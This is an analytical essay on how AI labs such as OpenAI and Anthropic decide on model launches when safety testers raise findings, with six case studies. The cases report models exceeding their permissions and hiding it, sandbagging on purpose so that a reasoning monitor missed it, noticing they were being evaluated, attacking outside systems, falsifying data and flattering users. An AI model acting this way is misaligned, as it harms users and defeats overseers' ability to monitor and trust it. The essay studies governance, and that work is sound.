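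xAI's arrangements are the hardest to make out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recalls Elon Musk saying that the company had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. This is a second-hand remark, and it fits poorly with the idea of named risk owners. If everyone is responsible for a finding, a tester doesn't know whose answer to wait for.

### Findings too small for the rules

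Labs wrote these frameworks for disasters. OpenAI limits its framework to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The imaginary lab expects its repaired model to give a password stealer to two or three people, perhaps as many as twelve. That would be bad for their victims, but far less than the harm OpenAI describes.

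The finding might still matter at OpenAI as evidence about a more dangerous model. The company tracks whether its models can make biological or chemical weapons, hack, or speed up AI research, and it defines a "High" and a "Critical" level for each ability. A model reaches High in hacking if, for example, it can attack reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish without help. OpenAI's rules bar it from launching such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a disguised work ticket gets past those safeguards once in 400 attempts, a more ambitious criminal might use the same disguise to get help with something worse.

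Anthropic's policy is also about catastrophes. Its main thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and the automation of research. They don't cover hacking, which Mowshowitz finds odd. But *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the company told investors its Frontier Red Team analyses each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use.

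For many red-team findings, the published frameworks don't specify who decides. A lab may have good internal rules for those cases, but outsiders can't check whether it follows them. This gap is easy to miss because the frameworks are long and cover the rarest harms in detail.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Suppose OpenAI had built the imaginary model and thought it might have reached High in hacking. Staff would first run automated tests, with scores set in advance to show when a model may have crossed a threshold. They would test a version that almost never refuses, to measure what the model can do for a determined attacker. The results would go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders.

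The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it isn't sure, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include red-teaming by human experts. Staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works, the residual risk, and any notable limits to the information. The one success in 400 attempts would belong in this report.

The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides whether to launch and accepts any remaining risk.

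The group has more influence than the word "advisory" suggests. It approves the descriptions of how each kind of disaster might happen and makes the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. The rule about safeguards also applies once a model is found to be High, so the chief executive can't simply say that none are required.

But the chief executive can also decide without the group. OpenAI states that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". It is reasonable to worry that advisers could block every launch by never finishing their review, but a deadline would also have prevented that. Under OpenAI's rule, if the group wants another month of tests and the launch date arrives first, the chief executive may launch. If the group could place a hold, the model would be kept back until somebody overruled the hold.

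The chief executive or delegate also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI expects the post to rotate. A chief executive who wanted friendlier advice would therefore need to replace only one person, and could do it when everybody already expected a change. Dismissing the head of a red team just before a launch would look far worse. Nothing in the framework suggests that OpenAI designed the terms for this purpose, and rotation does bring in new perspectives. It would be safer if the board chose the chair.

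OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. A red-teamer could use this right to find out whether the group had heard about the disguised work tickets, and could complain under the company's policy on raising concerns if someone had left the finding out. The red-teamer would have no grounds for complaint if the group had heard about the tickets and the chief executive had rejected its advice, because the framework allows that.

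OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead with major launches. This is fairly close to the signed override in the imaginary lab's rules, but OpenAI doesn't promise to reveal whether its advisers objected, and it may redact or summarise what it publishes.

The board can reverse the chief executive's decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, but the framework doesn't require anyone to tell it about a disagreement before launch. If the lab has published the model's weights, reversing the decision a week later wouldn't undo the release.

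One rule looks more like an automatic stop. If a model reaches Critical, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. A tester's evidence could trigger this rule, but the tester couldn't invoke it. OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming model Astra.

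In May 2026 OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes internal practices that go further than the law requires.

### How Anthropic approves a risk report

Anthropic used to have a fixed rule for when to pause. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the first version of the policy set levels of ability and the protections each one required. If Anthropic couldn't put the next level's protections in place before its models reached that level, it would pause development and deployment.

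In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. It says that if a careful lab paused while others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful lab would lose its chance to do safety research.

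That could be true, but the argument would have suited a company that wanted to keep up with its rivals either way. Anthropic admits that the situation it describes had not yet arisen. Whatever its wider merits, the change reduces testers' influence, because a finding no longer triggers a pause by itself and executives weigh it along with other considerations.

Anthropic still promises to pause under some conditions. If it has a model that can automate or greatly speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all competitors with models that capable have strong protections and its own are worse. In both cases, Anthropic judges what its competitors are doing.

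Anthropic's main document is now the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The company's experts assess the dangers and write a draft. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models.

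Afterwards they must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses most of the directors. This is one of the better parts of the policy, because if a red-teamer's written objection is among the comments, the chief executive can't keep it from the board without breaking the rule. But the board receives the objection only after the executives have decided, so the directors would have to reverse the decision to act on it.

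Most launches also don't coincide with a report. At one major release about every 110 days, a lab that reported every six months would usually launch one or two models between reports. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it launches a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. But the full procedure, with its drafts, comments and notice to the board, applies to the periodic report.

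### When a rival's model is part of the argument

The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report for one kind of decision. This requirement applies when Anthropic judges that the industry is imposing a high risk on the world but still wants to go ahead, and a major part of its argument is that its own models add relatively little to the risk from other companies' models.

Suppose Anthropic's experts put the yearly chance of some disaster at 2.0% with the company's new model on sale and 1.9% without it. The executives could argue that 2.0% is acceptable given the model's benefits, and they could approve that argument themselves. Or they could admit that 2.0% is too high but argue that the model adds only a tenth of a percentage point, which would need approval from the board and the Trust. Executives in a hurry have a reason to prefer the first argument, even if the second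 is more honest. The policy doesn't say who decides whether comparisons with rivals played a "major role".

Sharma also asks who makes sure Anthropic obtains the required approvals before it proceeds. Part of the answer is that many people can check. Until July 2026, the policy entitled all staff with regular clearance to the complete report. They now receive a version with minimal redactions, and at least 200 employees receive the complete one. Anthropic restricted access because some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely. That is a fair reason, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice a bad argument.

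OpenAI's rule for the same problem lets it relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit what the company may do, but the board doesn't have to approve. Anthropic's rule instead limits who may make the decision. A lab could adopt both rules with little extra work.

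### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The second signature at Anthropic should help most when the officer has less to lose from a delay than the chief executive does. Both people who have held the post came from the research side. The first was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's chief technology officer. He later became chief architect, with a focus on training large models, according to the online profile *Sam McCandlish*. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024, according to a second profile, *Jared Kaplan*. Kaplan had earlier co-written a well-known paper on how language models improve with more data and computing power.

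This resembles the dual-hat arrangement at the NSA and Cyber Command, because the person who approves a model has also helped lead model development. One advantage is that a chief scientist is unlikely to be misled by a weak test and may see sooner than an outsider why a safeguard will fail.

The effect of this arrangement depends on how the officer weighs delay. On the figures used earlier, a launch is worthwhile at any risk up to 10%, but a leader who feels delays twice as strongly as harms will launch at any risk below 20%. If the chief executive and the officer both weigh delay that way, the second signature changes nothing. An officer who had no research to protect and felt delays and harms equally would refuse every launch with a risk between 10% and 20%. This assumes the officer is allowed to refuse, but Anthropic's policy gives the decision to the two of them together and has no rule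 for disagreements.

The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, makes sure it has enough resources, reviews major contracts, and receives complaints that someone has broken it. A bookkeeper would want these duties divided among several people, because if the officer approved a launch on a generous reading of the policy, a complaint about that reading might go to the same officer.

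Anthropic has dealt with part of this problem. Staff can complain anonymously and choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one of the recipients must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all complaints, justified or not. The company also promises to protect complainants from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop anyone raising safety concerns in public. These rules would help a red-teamer whose test the company had skipped, but not one whose finding the two executives had read before deciding to accept the risk.

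### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic's ownership structure gives outsiders more power on paper than they have at most companies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board through a special class of shares that pay it nothing. The Trust is supposed to consist of financially disinterested people with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security.

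The founders also have a special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. When a Risk Report goes to the board for approval, the directors include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who is one of the two people who signed it. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, and expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay. Ordinary investors could do little about it. Sharma notes that an outside shareholder, or a group of them, must hold at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year before suing to enforce the Trust's terms, and must keep that stake until the case ends. Voting trustees and the company have separate rights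 to enforce the terms.

The Trust's power over the board is also slow. It can replace directors who keep approving bad launches, which may make the others more careful, but it can't replace them in the week before a release. It has smaller powers for particular decisions. Anthropic (2026) lists three that the company added in April: the Trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the reviewers, and gets regular briefings.

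The Trust had not asked for a review of the August 2026 report by the time Mowshowitz read it, though METR later reviewed one section. Mowshowitz thought the Trust should at least ask for a review next time. Outsiders can't tell whether the Trust considered asking for one and saw no need.

When an outside review takes place, Anthropic sets fairly strict terms. The reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the work and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their opinion could arrive more than five weeks after the executives' decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board looks at the report, and may later require this.

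### Who may move a threshold

A written limit protects testers only if the people it restrains can't easily change it. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and two of them altered the threshold for automated research. Under the July change, AI greatly speeding up the work does not meet the threshold if overall progress stays level or slows. Anthropic logged the change and gave its reasons, and the threshold is hard to define.

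Mowshowitz expects that a lab would change or ignore a threshold in such rules if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and would treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it hadn't. Mowshowitz thinks release decisions have been good so far, but wants labs to keep to their thresholds even when doing so seems silly, because otherwise the commitment is of little use.

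Anthropic's actions in November count somewhat against the first half of that prediction. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company announced, in an amendment to its share filing, that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

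The difference matters because Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses this same threshold. If the company as a whole has met the threshold but no particular model has, it is unclear whether the review is required yet. Anthropic could remove the doubt by having the next report reviewed anyway.

The two labs also differ in who can rewrite the rules. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and sends a recommendation through the ordinary process to the chief executive, who decides. OpenAI's chief executive also decides on launches, and so could in principle loosen a limit and then approve a model under it, though the board could reverse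 either decision. Anthropic's procedure is better, and it may need to be, because the company changes its rules often. Another Anthropic policy, on the pace of AI development, is due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Marks from outside

Anthropic pays for an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The review doesn't assess whether its decisions were wise. In an earlier check of its own, in 2024, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The second lapse matters more, because a test without those techniques may miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic thought the risk from both lapses was minimal.

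Anthropic also evaluates its own red-teaming. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for successful attacks. The goal covered only the filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met it with an automated system in October, almost three months early. Anthropic had compared the system with bounties that ran from April to September. A lab with an automated attacker has less need of outsiders to find flaws, but it needs them as much as before to judge whether the comparison was fair and to insist that the lab respond when the system finds something.

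Several nonprofits grade labs on safety, but their grades are poor evidence on whether a red team at one lab is more likely to be heard than a red team at another. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French group, scored the companies' risk management and gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. That December the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. Both graders considered even the best labs mediocre. However, their scores cover much more than who decides on a launch, depend on how the graders weighted the parts, and came before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

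Sharma, who helps write international standards for AI, suggests that investors ask who has the authority to pause a launch, whether the company has the money to sustain the delay, and what happens to managers who bypass the rules. Of these questions, the frameworks neglect the one about money. Sharma would have the finance chief work out, before each launch, what a 90-day delay would do to cash, customers and pay. If the delay would cause a crisis, the authority to pause means little, whoever holds it.

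By that standard, Anthropic looked fairly safe in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz counted about $131 billion in cash on hand. But the company had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, so a long interruption in sales would hurt it more than you would expect from its cash alone.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe how they review tests and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance ensures that this happens. The law doesn't prescribe the form of that governance, so a lab could comply by writing that its chief executive reads the red team's report and then decides alone.

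The law does more for individual testers. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to a superior. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company and monthly updates on their reports. Officers and directors get a summary each quarter. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, though the password stealer probably still would not reach it.

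New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect at the start of 2027, closely follows the Californian law. It also requires developers to describe their internal governance but gives testers no power over a release.

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to a rule about who should do what. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under the safety and security chapter, a company divides responsibility for the most serious risks. A committee of the board or another independent body oversees them, managers who run research or products are responsible for managing them, a senior person supports and monitors the work, and internal or external auditors check it. Companies are also expected to give the staff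 who assess risks enough independence and suitable incentives.

Under the European code, the senior person who monitors risk cannot also be responsible for research or product development. If Anthropic treated its Responsible Scaling Officer as that person, a chief science officer could not hold the post. The company may well have given the European role to somebody else, which would satisfy the code without changing who signs its Risk Reports. Even a full separation would not let testers stop a launch, because the code doesn't give that power to the person who monitors risk.

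California's law could still make a hold much stronger if a lab chose to create one. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. So if the imaginary lab wrote its five-day procedure into that framework and the head of product launched during a hold, the company would have broken the law as well as its own policy. The fine is small compared with the revenue from a major model, but most chief executives would want to avoid having to explain a violation to the attorney general.

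Labs can avoid this by putting their promises in a document the law doesn't cover. Anthropic handles its duties under SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators and included only the "relevant parts" of its Preparedness Framework. A promise about who may stop a release is therefore legally binding only if the lab repeats it in the document the law covers. The lab can amend that document, but SB 53 requires it to publish any significant change and its reasons within 30 days, so it could not remove a hold in secret.

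## What labs did when findings met a launch date

A lab's written rules show who should decide on a launch, but not what that person does when a bad finding arrives a month beforehand. Six cases from 2023 to 2026 give some idea. The same questions apply to each, though outsiders can seldom answer all of them: who tested the model, what they found, who decided on the launch, whether the finding was binding, and what happened next.

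### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell slightly short on safety. OpenAI had planned an October launch and could have announced the model on 29 September at DevDay, its developer conference.

OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns during internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). They found that the model went beyond its assigned tasks by using outside tools and services without asking permission, and that it tried to hide what it had or hadn't done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said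 the model did worse than its predecessor on both counts.

The two failings make each other worse. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 2% of tasks and admits it nine times out of ten. Users who rely on the model's own account will miss an overstep in 0.2% of tasks. If a new version oversteps in 4% of tasks and admits it only six times out of ten, those users will miss an overstep in 1.6% of tasks, eight times as many.

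Outsiders don't know who inside OpenAI decided to cancel the launch. Jain explained the decision to reporters but may not have made it. Under OpenAI's written rules, the chief executive or a delegate decides on launches after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. Most likely, then, the researchers reported their results and somebody in the leadership cancelled the launch. But Jain might have been the delegate, or the results might have crossed a limit that OpenAI had set in advance, which would have left the leadership little to decide. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the cancellation but said "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made" (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

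Jain's comparison suggests that the standard for release may have been the previous model. If so, the standard depends on what the lab has already released. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A new model with 50 flags would fail if compared with Astra but pass if compared with Sol. This kind of standard rises whenever a lab releases a safer model, which helps the testers, but one careless release would lower it for every later model.

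The cancellation also hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because the company still had plenty to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had come out the week before. On the day of the conference, OpenAI added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on that model. A lab whose only new model had failed the same tests would have been under far more pressure to launch it.

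Jackson reports that OpenAI plans to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it works on the failings. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause. If the next version passes those tests, the researchers will need new ones to find out whether it has become more honest or has only learned to pass the old ones.

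### GPT-6 Astra's rating, pause and launch

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, although testers had found serious problems with it too. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for hacking.

The rating took several weeks. On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached that level. It promised more tests, slower development of Astra, and a pause on internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. It also told the White House, which hadn't required it to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September.

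The system card supports the rating. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They could supervise the model but couldn't give it ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. It also broke into the core of an operating system within 12 hours.

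The outside firm Irregular got a milder result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra failed all seven challenges in the top tier. OpenAI could have used these results to argue for a lower rating, but it chose Critical based on its own evidence. That counts in its favour, though a Critical rating also advertises the model as powerful.

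OpenAI says it paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which other OpenAI models had broken into an outside company's systems. By this account, the pause was a response to the incident, not to the rating, and OpenAI used the time to secure its training infrastructure. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

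When OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was pausing some model work, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this to suggest that Astra was showing signs of misalignment. Two weeks later, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both accounts could be right if the worrying signs came from an early version, or from one of the later models whose training OpenAI held back.

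This case hardly tested OpenAI's rule to halt work on a Critical model until it has worked out adequate safeguards. OpenAI slowed some work and paused other work while it strengthened protections. It then announced in a single post that the model was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release, so nobody outside the company saw the rule stop something that an executive wanted to continue.

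The same post described a new wave of red-teaming as still under way. The leadership may have seen most of the results by then, and the system card reported the results two days later. But a red team will find it hard to change a conclusion that the company has announced while the team is still working.

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra's system card gives a clearer account of who decided than anything OpenAI published about GPT-6.1. Staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. The group seems to have agreed, though the card doesn't record whether any member objected.

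### What the outside testers couldn't establish

Apollo Research had only three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra before its launch. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in 41% and 51% of samples at the two highest reasoning settings, Astra's private reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

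The UK's AI Security Institute also had limited time and couldn't finish its tests of how easily people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent. It did complete the simulations in which Astra attacked open-source projects, and OpenAI included the results in the system card. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The lower figure is reassuring only if customers write such instructions.

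In its own tests, OpenAI found a problem that it couldn't fix before launch. The company monitors its models partly by reading their written reasoning. Testers told Astra to answer questions about dangerous topics badly on purpose and to avoid detection. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this covertly.

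OpenAI launched Astra anyway, mainly because its alignment tests suggested that the model was less likely than its predecessor to misbehave. That is a reasonable argument for accepting weaker monitoring, but it relies on tests that a model may recognise as tests. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of these limits, adding that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

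Under the imaginary lab's rules, the red team could hold a release if the tests couldn't show that a failure was rare enough. Apollo's result might have met that condition if OpenAI had set a limit for deception and given somebody the power to enforce it. Instead, OpenAI described the uncertainty in the system card and put the model on sale. That doesn't prove the launch was wrong, since a fourth or fifth day of testing might have changed nothing.

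OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, although both models overstepped their instructions in tests. The most likely reason is that OpenAI's own tests showed GPT-6 Astra improving on its predecessor and GPT-6.1 getting worse. But the UK institute later reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Whether a model counts as an improvement depends on which tests are given the most weight, and OpenAI decides that as well as whether to launch.

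### Anthropic restricts Mythos and pauses general releases

Anthropic instead limited Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, to selected companies, including Apple, because it can exploit software flaws as well as find them, MacRumors (2026) reported in August. Anthropic had released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

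Anthropic's Frontier Red Team probably did the testing, since it checks each model for hacking abilities before release. The main thresholds in the company's published policy don't cover hacking, so they didn't require anyone to act on the finding, and Anthropic restricted Mythos because somebody there thought it should. A product manager explained the June release to the press, while at OpenAI the head of safety systems explained the cancellation, but a spokesperson's job title is poor evidence of who made the decision.

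Testers can persuade a lab to restrict a release more easily than to cancel it. The lab keeps some customers, who can use the model to find flaws in their own products. Executives also have an option between full release and cancellation, which makes them less likely to dismiss the finding altogether. But finding more flaws helps only if somebody has time to fix them, and Apple recently restricted submissions to its bug bounty because it was struggling with the number of reports.

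In August Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. By the end of November, Dario Amodei had announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

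This pause covers every new frontier model, even untested ones, which makes it harder for a head of product to argue that a particular model deserves an exception. Like Google's error budget, it stops launches until something improves, but an error budget has a numerical threshold. If Anthropic doesn't set a threshold for its filters, executives could decide the filters are good enough just when they most want to launch.

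A few days earlier, on 24 November, Axios had reported employees' worries about unreleased models. Such worries deserve attention because staff see models months before anyone else. But a worry alone isn't a finding, and to compare it with the other cases, an outsider would need to know what a test had shown, who had heard about it and what they had done.

### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

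OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most candid account of a lab overriding its testers. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

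The people who decided on the launch had three kinds of evidence. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI had also asked in-house experts to talk to the model, as it does before each launch. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem.

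OpenAI launched the model because its numbers were favourable, even though a few people were uneasy about it. OpenAI later described that decision as the wrong call.

The mistake is more understandable than it looks in hindsight, because an executive who cancelled every update that struck an expert as slightly odd would launch very little. But the experts' vague complaint was the only evidence of the actual fault. The user trial couldn't have settled the matter, because people tend to like flattery. A trial with ten times as many users would have measured their approval more precisely without showing whether the model was good for them.

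Afterwards OpenAI changed its launch rules. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if nobody could measure the problem precisely and the user data looked good. This gave testers' impressions more weight but didn't let testers block a launch themselves, since the company still decides whether an impression is serious enough.

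Almost seventeen months later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly for deception, which was on that list. The new rule may have made the cancellation easier. But the rule was written for the hard case where test scores look good and an experienced tester is still uneasy, and GPT-6.1 also had poor scores.

### The warning about Bard

Google's release of its chatbot Bard in March 2023 is an older and more disputed case. Google was hurrying to respond to ChatGPT, which had appeared the previous November. The New York Times article *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Grant and Weise, 2023) reports that two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group wrote a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the launch. They thought Bard made false and dangerous statements and its safeguards weren't enough.

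Two people familiar with the process told the Times that the group's director, Jen Gennai, then changed the document, removing the recommendation and playing down the risks. Gennai disputed this, telling the newspaper that the changes corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. Because Bard was an experiment, Gennai said, the reviewers weren't supposed to give an opinion on whether to go ahead.

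If Google had given its reviewers only the power to report, a director could fairly remove a recommendation they had no authority to make, and the decision-makers would still have read how serious the reviewers thought the risks were. The other alleged edit, softening the description of those risks, would be much worse because it would change the finding itself. A rule that testers may only report therefore needs a second rule that nobody else may edit the report.

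*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Alba and Love, Bloomberg, 2023) reports that one employee asked Bard how to land a plane and got advice that would have led to a crash. Gennai told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders from product, research and business made the decision and approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers.

Google said it released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates, so the reviewers may have had some influence. But the senior leaders may not have received the reviewers' original evaluation. Sending it to them and Gennai at the same time would have prevented the dispute, because Gennai could have written a separate note explaining where the reviewers were wrong.

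### The six cases together

| Case | Who tested | What they found | Who decided | Did the finding bind that person? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Two Google reviewers | Not ready to launch | Senior leaders at Google | No | A limited launch; dispute over edits to the warning |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI's expert testers, alongside a user trial | Behaviour felt slightly off; users liked it | OpenAI | No | Launch, withdrawal within days, new launch rules |
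| Mythos, 2026 | Probably Anthropic's Frontier Red Team | Can exploit flaws as well as find them | Anthropic; person unknown | Not under the main published thresholds | Access for selected companies, then a safer version |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI staff and several outside groups | Critical hacking ability; harder to monitor | OpenAI's leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Partly: it required safeguards, which the leadership judged sufficient | A delay, then a launch in stages |
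| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | Worse than its predecessor at staying in scope and reporting honestly | OpenAI; person unknown | Unknown | Cancelled launch; work continues on the same base model |
| Anthropic's pause, November 2026 | Unknown | Filters against misuse need to improve | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | Unknown | No general release of new frontier models for now |

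In 2023 and 2025 the company launched despite the warning, while in 2026 the findings led to a delay, restrictions or a cancellation. Testers may have gained influence, but the models also became more dangerous. A finding that a model can break into a browser would get more attention than a finding that a chatbot gives bad advice about landing a plane, even if testers had no more authority than before.

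None of the six cases shows a tester stopping a launch that a named executive wanted, or an executive signing a public override that sets out a tester's objection, as the head of NASA effectively did for the shuttle Discovery. The closest is OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update, which the company wrote after the launch had gone wrong.

### Why public cases can mislead

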